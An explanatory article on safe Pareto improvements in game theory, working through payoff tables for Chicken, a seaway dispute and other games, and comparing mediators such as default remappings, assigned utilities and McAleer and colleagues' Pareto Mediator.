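# Safe Pareto improvements through mediators that preserve expected utilities

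## Games, expected utility and improvements that need no forecast of play

Game theory studies situations in which each participant's result depends partly on what the others do. Often all of them could do better under a binding agreement than by acting separately. For example, two countries that might fight over a strait could both gain from a treaty that rules out fighting. The treaty must specify an outcome to replace the fight, and whether a country gains from that outcome depends on what would have happened without the treaty. A government convinced that its rival was about to back down will therefore refuse terms that everyone else considers generous.

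A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) avoids that dispute. It is a change to a game that, however the players would have played the original, leaves no player worse off and, in at least one possible case, leaves someone better off. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the concept in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, which appeared in short form at a 2021 conference and in full in a journal in 2022. Such a change can be made through a mediator, a trusted person, contract or protocol that receives the players' moves and carries out an outcome by a rule fixed in advance.

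### Payoff tables and expected utility

A game in its simplest form consists of players, a list of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player at every outcome, where an outcome is a combination of one action per player. The players choose without seeing each other's choices. A payoff table lists all the outcomes and their payoffs. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can Dare (drive on) or Swerve. The version below, Symmetric Chicken, comes from *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026).

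| Symmetric Chicken | Dare | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

Player 1 picks the row, Player 2 picks the column, and each cell lists Player 1's payoff first. Driving on while the other swerves is worth 5, swerving alone is worth 1, and a crash is a disaster for both.

The payoffs are utilities: numbers for how much a player values an outcome, all things considered. A player who is unsure what the other will do can multiply each utility by its probability and add up the results. The sum is the expected utility of the action, and the usual assumption is that players prefer the action for which it is higher. Suppose Player 1 thinks that Player 2 will Dare with probability *p*. Then:

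- Dare is worth −9*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 14*p*
- Swerve is worth 1*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − 2*p*

Daring is better than swerving as long as *p* is below 1/6. A driver who thinks *p* is 1/20 expects 4.3 from daring and 2.9 from swerving, so she dares. If she thinks *p* is 1/2, she expects −2 from daring and 2 from swerving, so she swerves.

So what a player should do depends on a forecast, which the table doesn't contain. The standard tool for narrowing down the possible outcomes is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. Symmetric Chicken has three. In one, Player 1 dares and Player 2 swerves. In another, the roles are reversed. In the third, each player dares with probability 1/6 and has an expected utility of 8/3 (about 2.67). Predicting which equilibrium the players will reach, if they reach one at all, is the problem of equilibrium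 selection.

### Dominated actions and the Seaway Dispute

A player can rule out some actions without forecasting what others will do. One action strictly dominates another if it gives the player a higher payoff whatever everyone else does. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's version, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. Defecting therefore gives a player 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 2 instead of 1 if the other defects. So both players should defect, and they get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

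Dominance fully determines play in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In most games it only narrows down what players might do, as in the Seaway Dispute from *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026). Melting ice has opened a shipping passage between two countries. Part of the passage lies in territory that already belongs to one country or the other, but most of it was unclaimed ice. Each country decides whether to claim the full seaway (F) or only the disputed part (P), and whether to press its claim with its navy (N) or by a diplomatic announcement (A).

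| Seaway Dispute | PA | PN | FA | FN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PA** | 2, 2 | 0, 5 | 10, −10 | 10, −10 |
| **PN** | 5, 0 | −10, −10 | 10, −10 | 10, −10 |
| **FA** | −10, 10 | −10, 10 | 2, 2 | −1, 8 |
| **FN** | −10, 10 | −10, 10 | 8, −1 | −50, −50 |

If both countries make claims of the same size, the game resembles Chicken. A navy beats an announcement, two announcements lead to shared control, and two navies lead to war. War is far worse when both claims are full and each country is invading the other. If only one country claims the other's territory, international outrage gives its rival the advantage, which explains the −10, 10 cells.

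Now compare the rows PA and FA. Country 1 gets 2, 0, 10 and 10 from PA across the four columns, and −10, −10, 2 and −1 from FA. PA is better every time, so it strictly dominates FA, and the same check shows that it strictly dominates FN. (PN doesn't strictly dominate either of them, because all three pay −10 against a rival that plays PN. Strict dominance allows no ties.) The table is symmetric, so Country 2 can drop its full claims too. What remains is the top left corner:

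| Reduced Seaway Dispute | PA | PN |
|---|---|---|
| **PA** | 2, 2 | 0, 5 |
| **PN** | 5, 0 | −10, −10 |

Here dominance gives out. Sending the navy is better against an announcement (5 against 2) and worse against a navy (−10 against 0).

Removing one player's strictly dominated actions can make another player's actions strictly dominated. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's Negotiation Game, Alice can slip loopholes into a contract, and Bob can insist on a simple contract that leaves less room for them. Loopholes benefit Alice whatever Bob does, so we remove her loophole-free options first. Bob has no strictly dominated option before this removal, because simple and complicated contracts are equally good for him if Alice adds no loopholes. Afterward, he does strictly better by insisting on simplicity, so we remove his complicated contracts too. The reduced game is the game that remains when no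 player has a strictly dominated action left, and its outcomes are the surviving outcomes. The order of removal does not affect the reduced game.

All of this assumes that real players would avoid dominated actions, and that deleting those actions would not otherwise change play. Game theorists have rarely questioned this assumption, and Oesterheld and Conitzer regard it as mild. They add that it becomes implausible when the players meet repeatedly or can make further credible commitments while playing. For example, a country that expects to face the same rival every year might well cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though cooperating is a dominated action.

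### Joint lotteries and Pareto improvements

Players who can bind themselves can choose a joint lottery over the outcomes in the table as well as a single outcome. For example, they can agree in advance on one outcome if a coin they both see lands heads and another if it lands tails. Such a lottery is called a correlated strategy profile. Its payoff to each player is the expected utility, the average of that player's payoffs weighted by their probabilities. In the Seaway Dispute, an even lottery between (FN, FA) and (FA, FN) gives each country ½ × 8 + ½ × (−1) = 3.5.

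Neither country would play FN or FA without an agreement, because both are dominated. But a binding agreement can use any outcome in the original table, including those in the removed rows and columns. This is why the even lottery can have a higher total payoff (7) than any outcome in the reduced game (at most 5).

A payoff profile lists one payoff for each player. One profile is a Pareto improvement on another if no player gets less from it, and a strict Pareto improvement if at least one player also gets more. The profile (3.5, 3.5) is a strict Pareto improvement on shared control at (2, 2) and on war. It isn't a Pareto improvement on (5, 0), since Country 1 would lose 1.5. A profile is Pareto optimal within a set if the set contains no strict Pareto improvement on it.

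### Why the players cannot settle on one payoff

Whether both countries would want to agree to (3.5, 3.5) depends on their view of default play, which is how they would play the original game without a mediator or an agreement.

Suppose each country expects to send its navy, see the other back down, and collect 5. Each would then want at least 5 from any agreement, so an agreement would have to give them at least 10 in total. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) note in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, a longer version of the paper, that the highest total in the table is 7, at (FN, FA) and its mirror image. A lottery's total is an average of totals from the table, so it cannot exceed 7 either, and no agreement can satisfy both countries.

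This can happen even if neither country is certain of victory. If a country plans to send its navy and puts the chance of meeting the other navy at *q*, it expects 5 − 15*q*. Whenever both countries put *q* below 1 in 10, their expectations add up to more than 7, the highest total possible, so any agreement on a single payoff profile gives at least one of them less than it expects. The two forecasts can't both be right, because if both countries act on them, both navies sail. Each country then gets −10 instead of the 3.5 it turned down. Similarly, in Symmetric Chicken, where the highest total is 6, no single payoff profile satisfies both drivers if each plans to dare and thinks the other will do so with probability below 1/7.

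Discussing their forecasts might help if the players had an incentive to be honest, but a stated forecast is also a bargaining position. Suppose a country privately expects about 2 from the seaway. If it persuades its rival that it expects 4, it will seem willing to accept only agreements that give it at least 4, which leave at most 3 for the rival. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that in Chicken, a player might claim to expect its favourite equilibrium whatever it really believes, because the claim amounts to "I'm going to Dare, so you should Swerve."

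The players may also have no forecast to report. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume players who are unable or unwilling to assign probabilities to how the game would go, a condition known as Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight. Even a careful analyst may have no principled way to assign these probabilities, because no general procedure for choosing among equilibria is widely accepted.

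The two examples are symmetric, so one could object that the players should expect the symmetric equilibrium. In the reduced Seaway Dispute, each country would then send its navy with probability 3/13 and expect 20/13, about 1.54. If both accepted that forecast, an agreement on (3.5, 3.5) would more than double what each expects, and this would solve the problem. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, a draft of the journal paper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) respond to this objection for a symmetric game of their own. They say that they use symmetry only for simplicity, that games are generally asymmetric, and that some games have one equilibrium that stands out, but in many it is unclear which one the players should choose. That seems right, and even in the symmetric case the objection only shows what the countries could agree on if they shared a theory of how they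 would otherwise behave.

Stronger commitment doesn't remove the difficulty. Folk theorems show that, with suitable commitment devices, almost any feasible payoff profile can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least what that player could secure alone. The players must then choose among many enforceable agreements, which again raises the question of what each would have received without the chosen agreement.

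### Improvements that hold however the game would have gone

A new arrangement can be better for everybody in two different senses. The familiar one is an improvement in expectation. The players agree on one forecast of default play, compute each player's expected utility under it, and look for an arrangement that gives everyone more. Replacing the seaway game with (3.5, 3.5) based on the 1.54 forecast is an example. Such an improvement can still leave a player worse off. If Country 2 would have backed down, Country 1 gets 3.5 instead of 5.

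An SPI has to hold up case by case. Write Π(G) for the outcome the players would reach in a game G, where Π stands for their way of playing any game put in front of them, which nobody needs to know. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's definition, a new game G′ is an SPI on G if

u(Π(G′)) ≥ u(Π(G)) for every player, with certainty.

Here u gives the players' payoffs, judged by their original preferences. Oesterheld and Conitzer count the case in which nothing changes as an SPI, and call an SPI strict if some player gains with positive probability. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's definition requires the new outcome to be strictly better for some player under at least one way of playing that the assumptions allow. The definition given at the start follows theirs.

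"With certainty" means under every Π that satisfies two stated assumptions about play. One is the assumption about dominated actions. The other is that players treat two games alike if the games differ only in action labels and payoff scale. Neither assumption involves probabilities. The reasoning resembles strict dominance, but it compares options across models of play rather than across opponents' actions. In the 2021 draft, Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine a player who has several models of how the game might go but no probabilities over them. Such a player can still prefer an option that is at least as good under every model and better under some.

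The Prisoner's Dilemma is an easy case. Only one outcome survives the removal of dominated strategies, and it gives each player 2, so a binding agreement to cooperate for 3 each is an SPI. When several outcomes survive, a fixed payoff profile is safe only if it gives every player at least their best payoff among those outcomes. An SPI is called simple if every new outcome is at least as good for everyone as every surviving outcome.

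In the Seaway Dispute, a fixed profile would have to give each country 5, but their total payoff can't exceed 7. In Symmetric Chicken, it would also have to give each player 5, but the total can't exceed 6. So if either game has an SPI, the new payoffs must vary with what the players do. A country that would have won the standoff must get at least 5, while one that would have yielded can get less, as long as it gets no less than it would have in the original game.

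The players therefore don't have to agree on who deserves what. Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, emphasizes in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that SPIs don't need the shared notion of a fair deal on which the classic bargaining solutions rely. His broader definition of an SPI covers any transformation of the players' strategies that leaves every player at least as well off, whatever strategies they might have started with. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the same style of inference to comparing whole games, including rival mechanisms that each have several equilibria, without predicting which equilibrium the players would reach in any of them.

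### The mediator and the two senses of preserving expected utilities

Most work on SPIs doesn't use the word "mediator". Oesterheld and Conitzer have the players delegate to representatives who follow agreed instructions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe joint, binding commitments in which the players announce labels in a "token game" and must then act in the original game as the result prescribes. A mediator is whatever receives the announcements, draws the lottery and ensures that the prescribed outcome comes about. It might be a court enforcing a contract, cryptographic software, or just the players' concern for their reputations.

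Game theory uses the word "mediator" more widely, usually for a party that acts for the players who choose to delegate to it. Many such proposed mediators secure cooperation by punishing anyone who doesn't delegate. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) gives the example of a restaurant-booking platform that sends all its users to the same restaurant as someone who doesn't delegate, which harms everyone. It proposes instead a mediator that tries to maximise the utility of the players who delegate, subject to a Pareto improvement constraint. An SPI must also be a Pareto improvement on what the players would have done with no mediator at all, and the presence of a mediator can itself change what they do.

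That is why preserving expected utilities can mean two things.

One is exact delivery. If the mediator promises a payoff profile and carries it out by lottery, the lottery's expected payoffs must equal the promised ones. In the Seaway Dispute, the even lottery described above meets this condition for a promise of (3.5, 3.5), although one country gets 8 and the other −1. As Sauerberg and Oesterheld note in the longer version of their paper, the mediator delivers a promise exactly every time if it carries out a single outcome, but only in expectation if it uses a lottery. An SPI that relies on a lottery is therefore safe only in expectation. A country that would have yielded and received 0 is better off with an expected 3.5, but half the time it will still finish at −1. Players who maximise expected utility accept that risk because their utilities already reflect how much they dislike it, but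 a government that has to explain the −1 at home may not.

The other is that comparisons of expected utility stay the same. In Symmetric Chicken, a driver prefers Dare if the other driver's chance of daring is below 1/6, and Swerve if it is above. A mediator that alters the payoffs preserves these comparisons if drivers still prefer Dare below 1/6 and Swerve above it, so that each has the same reasons as before for choosing one action over the other.

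Either property can hold without the other. Suppose a mediator replaces every crash in Symmetric Chicken with the outcome in which both swerve. It can deliver the promised (3, 3) without a lottery. But Dare is now worth 5 − 2*p* and Swerve is still worth 3 − 2*p*, so Dare is better by 2 at every belief and there is no longer a dividing line. Suppose instead that a mediator promises to add 10 to every payoff in the table. The dividing line stays at 1/6, but the mediator can't keep its promise, because it would have to give each driver 13 when both swerve, and no lottery over the game's outcomes gives the two drivers a total expected payoff above 6.

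## Replacing outcomes one by one, and how this can change play

The simplest mediator leaves the players' choices alone and changes only the outcomes. It learns which outcome default play would have produced and replaces it with something at least as good for everyone. In the Seaway Dispute, for example, if both navies would have sailed, the mediator can replace the war with an even lottery between (FN, FA) and (FA, FN). This raises each country's expected utility from −10 to 3.5.

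Sauerberg and Oesterheld call a rule of this kind a default remapping. Write Ψ for the rule, so that Ψ(*a*) is the outcome or joint lottery that the mediator carries out if default play would have led to the surviving outcome *a*. The mediator can choose only from the feasible set, which consists of all the payoff profiles it is able to bring about. Here is one default remapping for the Seaway Dispute:

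| Default outcome | Default payoffs | What the mediator carries out | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both announce (PA, PA) | 2, 2 | ½ (FN, FA) + ½ (FA, FN) | 3.5, 3.5 |
| Only Country 1 sends its navy (PN, PA) | 5, 0 | ⅔ (FN, FA) + ⅓ (FA, FN) | 5, 2 |
| Only Country 2 sends its navy (PA, PN) | 0, 5 | ⅓ (FN, FA) + ⅔ (FA, FN) | 2, 5 |
| Both send their navies (PN, PN) | −10, −10 | ½ (FN, FA) + ½ (FA, FN) | 3.5, 3.5 |

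A country that would have won the standoff still gets 5, and its rival gets 2 instead of 0. The payoffs in each new profile add up to 7, the highest total in the game, so all four profiles are Pareto optimal.

### When a default remapping can help

Sauerberg and Oesterheld proved that some default remapping is an SPI exactly when at least one surviving outcome is not Pareto optimal within the feasible set. The proof is short because the mediator's result depends only on the remapping Ψ and on default play. If the players would have reached Π(G), the mediator carries out Ψ(Π(G)). The players don't play a new game, so there is no need to predict how they would react to one.

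Suppose first that every surviving outcome is Pareto optimal. An SPI must satisfy u(Ψ(*a*)) ≥ u(*a*) for every player and every surviving outcome *a*. No feasible profile gives one player more than *a* does without giving another less, so a remapping Ψ that meets this condition leaves every player's utility unchanged and isn't an SPI.

Now suppose some surviving outcome *a*\* is not Pareto optimal. Then the mediator can bring about an outcome or lottery that is at least as good as *a*\* for everyone and better for someone. Let Ψ(*a*\*) be that outcome or lottery, and let Ψ(*a*) = *a* for every other surviving outcome *a*. No player is ever worse off, and someone is better off if default play would have led to *a*\*. This completes the proof.

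The proof assumes that players avoid dominated actions, which limits the default outcomes to those in the reduced game. It does not assume that players treat two games alike if they differ only in labels and payoff scale.

In Symmetric Chicken, the payoffs add up to 6 in every cell except the crash, where they add up to −18, so the crash is the only outcome that a default remapping can improve. The mediator must leave (5, 1), (1, 5) and (3, 3) as they are, but it can replace (−9, −9) with (3, 3) or many other payoff profiles. A game whose payoffs add up to the same number in every cell has no SPI of this kind, because one player's gain is always another's loss.

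A computer can easily find a default remapping, because the mediator can choose the replacement for each outcome separately. For a surviving outcome *a*, the mediator looks for probabilities over all the outcomes in the original table that give every player at least u(*a*) in expectation and maximise the players' total gain. This is a linear program, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all linear. An SPI exists if the maximum gain is positive for at least one surviving outcome. Sauerberg and Oesterheld combined these searches into one program and showed that a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the table.

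Which outcomes the mediator can improve depends on whether it may use lotteries. If it may carry out only single outcomes, it can still prevent the war in the Seaway Dispute, but it can't improve on (2, 2), (5, 0) or (0, 5), because no cell in the table is a strict Pareto improvement on any of them.

### Revealing the default choices

To apply a default remapping, the mediator must know how the players would have acted without it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, but they give two cases in which others can learn a player's default. A player might intend to copy the strategy of a public figure, or to follow the recommendation of a forthcoming paper. If everyone knows about the plan, others can later look up what the player would have done and check whether the player kept a promise to do something else.

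Simply asking the players doesn't achieve this, because they can gain by lying. In the Seaway Dispute, a country that would have made an announcement does better under the remapping above if it reports "navy". It gets 5 instead of 3.5 if its rival reports an announcement, and 3.5 instead of 2 if its rival reports a navy. It should therefore report a navy whatever it would really have done. Sealed envelopes would stop a country from changing its report after seeing its rival's, but they wouldn't show that the report is true.

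A mediator that collects reports in effect creates a new game in which the reports are the moves. This is how the token games described earlier differ from a default remapping. In a token game, the mediator acts on the labels the players announce, so it doesn't need to know anything about their default play, but the players choose those labels with the consequences in mind.

### Representatives with assigned utilities

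The players can also hand the game to representatives and tell them to pursue goals that differ slightly from the players' own. Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate this with the Demand Game. Two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, have discovered oil in the desert between them. Each can demand the desert (D) or refrain (R), either with a military (M) or by sending only its leader (L).

| Demand Game | RM | DM | RL | DL |
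|---|---|---|---|---|
| **RM** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **DM** | 2, 0 | −3, −3 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **RL** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **DL** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A country with a military can invade one without, so both DM and RM strictly dominate both DL and RL. That leaves the top left corner of the payoff table, where both countries have militaries. If both play DM, they go to war and each gets −3.

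The countries' parliaments appoint commissions to make the decision, led by Alice and Bob. They trust the commissions' judgment more than their own, so by default each parliament simply tells its commission to do what is best for the country. Oesterheld and Conitzer propose that the parliaments instead tell both commissions to choose only between DL and RL, and to value the outcomes as follows:

| Assigned utilities | RL | DL |
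|---|---|---|
| **RL** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **DL** | 2, 0 | −3, −3 |

These are the payoffs of the military corner of the original game. They match the countries' true payoffs except at (DL, DL), which is worth 1 to each country but which the commissions treat as a disaster worth −3.

The argument that this is an SPI has three steps:

- The commissions would never play DL or RL in the original game, so their default play is the same as in the game with only DM and RM.
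- That smaller game and the new one are identical except for the labels. The commissions should therefore play DL where they would have played DM, and RL where they would have played RM.
- Three of the four outcomes have the same true payoffs as the outcomes they replace. War at (−3, −3) gives way to two unarmed demands at (1, 1).

So neither country is worse off in any case, and both gain 4 if there would have been a war. In the symmetric equilibrium of the military corner, each country demands with probability 1/4 and has an expected payoff of 0.75. War then has a probability of 1/16, so the new instructions raise each country's expected payoff by 4/16, to 1. The parliaments don't need to accept this or any other forecast to see that the new instructions can't make their countries worse off.

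The second step assumes that the labels don't matter, which one could dispute. A human commission may feel quite differently about sending a leader into the desert than about sending an army, and this could affect how boldly it acts. In the journal version, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider the related objection that context can draw players towards a particular outcome. They suggest including relevant context in the description of the game. The assumption would then either not apply, or require translating the context along with the actions.

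The parliaments must also make their instructions public and conditional on each other. If Bobbesia's commission were bound to choose between DL and RL no matter what, Aliceland could send its army and collect 5. Each instruction therefore applies only if the other country gives the matching one. Otherwise, the commission plays DM.

Each country would gain from a commission that secretly ignored its instructions, so publishing them is not enough. Suppose Alice acted on Aliceland's true payoffs while Bob followed his instructions. Demanding would then be worth 1 to her if Bob demands and 2 if he refrains, while refraining would be worth 0 if he demands and 1 if he refrains. She would always demand, and Bobbesia would get 0 whenever Bob refrained. Bobbesia therefore needs evidence that Alice decides as if (DL, DL) were worth −3.

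That is difficult to provide. Observers can see that Alice demanded the desert, but not how much she feared the other demand. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that making assigned utilities credible seems to require a lot of insight into how a representative makes decisions. They think this is sometimes achievable, but seems out of reach if the decisions take place in the minds of people with a stake in the outcome. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention two arrangements that might help. A country could pay a human representative according to the assigned utilities, or use a software agent whose goals are written into a publicly verifiable contract on a blockchain. Payment gives Alice a reason to avoid (DL, DL), but if she also cared about her country, she might still give some weight to the true payoff.

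### New strategies for the representatives

The Demand Game is a convenient example because the original table already contains an unarmed copy of the military conflict. Many games contain no such copy. Symmetric Chicken has no dominated actions, so the representatives have no spare actions to use. Sauerberg and Oesterheld note that if dominance eliminates no actions, assigned utilities can achieve at most a simple SPI. Symmetric Chicken has no simple SPI, because no feasible profile gives both drivers 5.

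Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore also consider a variant they call improved coordination. The players construct new strategies for their representatives and decide which feasible payoff profile each combination of strategies brings about. They can also still choose the utilities the representatives assign to these combinations. In Symmetric Chicken, the drivers could have their representatives choose between two labels, "bold" and "meek", with the same assigned utilities as Dare and Swerve. If both choose "bold", the drivers both swerve and get 3 each. The representatives still treat that combination as worth −9, so they have the same reasons to avoid it as they would to avoid a crash.

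According to Sauerberg and Oesterheld, improved coordination can achieve the same SPIs as a default remapping by all players, so it also helps whenever some surviving outcome is not Pareto optimal. It makes the search easier too, because players can find an SPI in polynomial time using newly constructed strategies. If the representatives must choose from the original actions, deciding whether an SPI exists is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Improved coordination doesn't reduce the need for transparency, since the representatives still have to act on assigned utilities.

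### Changes by one player alone

Sometimes only one player can reveal a default or instruct a representative credibly. Oesterheld and Conitzer's example is the Complicated Temptation Game, in which two players each deploy a robot. Each robot works on Project 1 or Project 2, and they do best if they work on the same one. They also share a resource. Robot 1 can give in to the temptation to steal it (T) or refrain (R), and Robot 2 can control access to it tightly (C) or leave access free (F).

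| Complicated Temptation Game | C1: control, Project 1 | C2: control, Project 2 | F1: free access, Project 1 | F2: free access, Project 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T1: steal, Project 1** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| **T2: steal, Project 2** | 1, 1 | 2, 4 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| **R1: refrain, Project 1** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 5, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **R2: refrain, Project 2** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 3, 5 |

Stealing strictly dominates refraining for Robot 1. Once we remove R1 and R2, controlling access strictly dominates leaving it free, so the reduced game is the top left corner. Every outcome in the bottom right corner is better for both players than its counterpart in the top left. For example, they get (5, 3) instead of (4, 2), and (3, 5) instead of (2, 4).

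If Player 1 can commit Robot 1 not to steal, Robot 2 no longer has a reason to control access, and play moves to the bottom right corner. But committing only to not stealing would also affect the choice of project. Under Player 1's true payoffs, R1 is better than R2 if Robot 2 works on Project 1 (5 versus 2) and equally good if Robot 2 works on Project 2 (3 each), so Robot 1 would never have a reason to prefer Project 2. This could hurt Player 2, who might have got 4 from both robots working on Project 2 and would now get 3 from both working on Project 1.

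Either method can prevent this. Player 1 can reveal which project Robot 1 would have chosen by default, and commit to R1 in place of T1 and R2 in place of T2. Or Player 1 can assign Robot 1 the utilities it had in the top left corner, which are 4, 1, 1 and 2. Player 2's payoffs in the bottom right corner are all 1 higher than those in the top left, so Robot 2 has the same reasons as before for choosing one project over the other.

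Player 1 could instead commit to R1. If Robot 2 then did what was best for Player 2, it would choose F1, and Player 1 would get 5 for certain. But Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that a player who forces an unfair result on others can't count on them to accept it. They cite experiments with the Ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the proposal, leaving both with nothing. Standard theory predicts that the responder will accept even a tiny share, but people often settle on an equal split.

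When only one player commits, the others still choose their own actions, so the new game must give them the same strategic choice as the old one. This makes finding an SPI much harder. Sauerberg and Oesterheld proved that deciding whether one player can achieve an SPI through a default remapping is NP-hard, even in two-player games.

### When the players foresee the replacement

Now suppose that drivers in Symmetric Chicken make their own choices, knowing that the mediator will turn a crash into (3, 3). They face this game:

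| Chicken without the crash | Dare | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | 3, 3 | 5, 1 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

Dare now strictly dominates Swerve, so both drivers dare, and each gets 3.

If Player 1 would have dared and Player 2 would have swerved by default, Player 1 would have got 5. She now gets 2 less, even though the mediator didn't lower any payoff in the table. Her default outcome still gives (5, 1), but the drivers no longer reach it because Player 2 now has no reason to swerve.

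An SPI requires the new result to be at least as good as Π(G), the outcome of the original game. If the players' choices are already fixed, the mediator carries out Ψ(Π(G)), and comparing the entries of the table one by one is enough. If the players choose with the replacement in view, they play a new game G′ and reach Π(G′). The entry-by-entry comparison is then enough only if Π(G′) corresponds to Π(G).

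The remapping for the Seaway Dispute fails in the same way. If both countries know about it, each does better by sending its navy than by making an announcement, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3.5 if the other makes an announcement, and 3.5 instead of 2 if the other sends its navy. Both therefore send their navies, and the mediator gives each 3.5. In both games, a mediator meant to adjust to the players' choices ends up delivering a single payoff profile. The result is the same as if the players had agreed on that profile directly, which a player who expected 5 by default would have refused to do.

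The foreseen replacement can still improve expected payoffs. If both drivers would have played the symmetric equilibrium of Symmetric Chicken, each would have expected 8/3, slightly less than the 3 from the replacement. But this depends on a shared forecast, which an SPI is supposed to make unnecessary.

Perhaps the mediator was just too generous, and a milder change would leave play nearly intact. We can test this by replacing the crash with a profile (*c*, *c*), where *c* lies between −9 and 3. The mediator can bring about any such profile with a lottery between a crash and both drivers swerving. If the other driver dares with probability *p*, daring is worth *cp* + 5(1 − *p*) and swerving is worth 3 − 2*p*. For *c* below 1, daring is better as long as

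*p* < 2 / (3 − *c*).

At *c* = −9 this is the original dividing line of 1/6, and it rises as soon as *c* does. It is also the probability with which each driver dares in the symmetric equilibrium, so that equilibrium changes too:

| Payoff to each driver after two Dares | Chance that a driver dares | Chance that both dare | Expected payoff per driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| −9 | 1/6 | 1/36 | 2.67 |
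| −3 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 2.33 |
| 0 | 2/3 | 4/9 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Raising the payoff for a crash from −9 to 0 lowers each driver's expected payoff by a full point in this equilibrium, because they dare four times as often, which more than cancels the benefit of the milder crash. If the drivers had fixed their choices beforehand, all of these replacements would have been SPIs. To preserve the dividing line between daring and swerving, the mediator would have to change the other payoffs along with the crash payoff, for example by applying a positive affine transformation to each player's payoffs.

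Insurers face a similar problem, known as moral hazard, when people take more risks because they have cover. DiGiovanni raises it for SPIs in general: agents who expect an SPI to make conflict less costly may choose higher demands from the outset. Others will foresee this, and will take part only if doing so doesn't encourage higher demands. DiGiovanni describes two conditions that they might impose:

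- **Participation independence:** an agent makes the same demands as it would have made if its counterpart had not taken part in the SPI.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** an agent makes the same demands as it would have made if it had known, before setting them, that its counterpart would not take part.

An agent can meet the first condition without meeting the second. For example, it might demand 60% of a pie whether or not its counterpart takes part, but it would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the counterpart wouldn't. DiGiovanni considers it an open question which of the two conditions others would insist on.

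This also affects the default remapping. Suppose a driver announces that she will copy a public figure, and the mediator looks up what that person would do. If she picked a reckless figure because she knew that the mediator prevents crashes, that person's choice is not her default. The replacement is safe only if the prospect of a mediator doesn't influence how the players decide they would play without one, for instance because they decide before they know there might be a mediator.

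### The Pareto Mediator

Stephen McAleer and colleagues designed a mediator in 2021 that replaces outcomes one by one while the players know the rule. In *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, they present it as a middle way between leaving players to themselves and having a central planner dictate what everyone does. It works as follows:

1. Every player submits an action and says whether the mediator may change it. Those who agree are the delegating players.
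2. The mediator works out the payoff that each delegating player would get if everyone's submitted actions went ahead.
3. If at least two players delegate, it looks for new actions for them that give none of them less than that payoff. It can't touch the actions of the other players.
4. Among the combinations that pass this test, it carries out one with the highest total payoff for the delegating players.

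In the paper's Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If both players defect and delegate, the mediator makes both cooperate, so each gets 2. If both delegate but only one defects, the mediator leaves the outcome unchanged, because no other outcome gives the defector 3. It is then an equilibrium for both players to defect and delegate, and they can't both do better even by deviating together.

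Earlier designs, which McAleer and colleagues call Punishing Mediators, rely on threats. If everyone delegates, a Punishing Mediator maximises the players' total payoff. If anyone refuses, it uses the delegating players' actions to minimise the total payoff of those who refused. This gives each player a strong reason to delegate if all the others do, but the punishment may also lower the payoffs of the players who delegated.

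Delegating to the Pareto Mediator carries less risk. McAleer and colleagues proved that in two-player games, delegating never leaves a player worse off than submitting the same action without delegating. If the other player doesn't delegate, nothing changes. If the other player does, the mediator ensures that neither gets less than the submitted actions would have given them. With more than two players, this guarantee can fail, and not delegating may even be the better choice. They also proved that, in two-player games, any equilibrium without randomisation in which both players delegate has at least as high a total payoff as any equilibrium without randomisation in the original game.

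They compared the two mediators in four experiments with simulated agents that learn from experience:

- **Random games:** They drew payoffs at random between 0 and 1. The Punishing Mediator did as well as the Pareto Mediator with two players and two actions each, but it fell further behind as they added players or actions. In games with many actions, few agents delegated to it.
- **Matching:** Every agent picks a partner, and two agents earn a reward if they pick each other. The Pareto Mediator pairs up the delegating agents who are left over. It achieved much higher rewards than the Punishing Mediator or no mediator, and its relative advantage grew with the number of agents.
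- **Restaurant bookings:** Agents booked tables at 300 restaurants with room for between 1 and 10 of them. The mediators predicted the agents' tastes from Yelp reviews. When the predictions were accurate, the Pareto Mediator came close to the total achieved by a central planner. When the agents also had strong private tastes that the reviews didn't capture, it did much better than the planner, which often sent agents to places they didn't like.
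- **Cleanup:** Two agents collect apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans a river. The agents learned to delegate to the Pareto Mediator 100% of the time, and both the average reward and the lower of the two agents' rewards were much higher than without a mediator. They never learned to delegate to the Punishing Mediator. It left the average about where it was without a mediator, but the worse-off agent did much worse.
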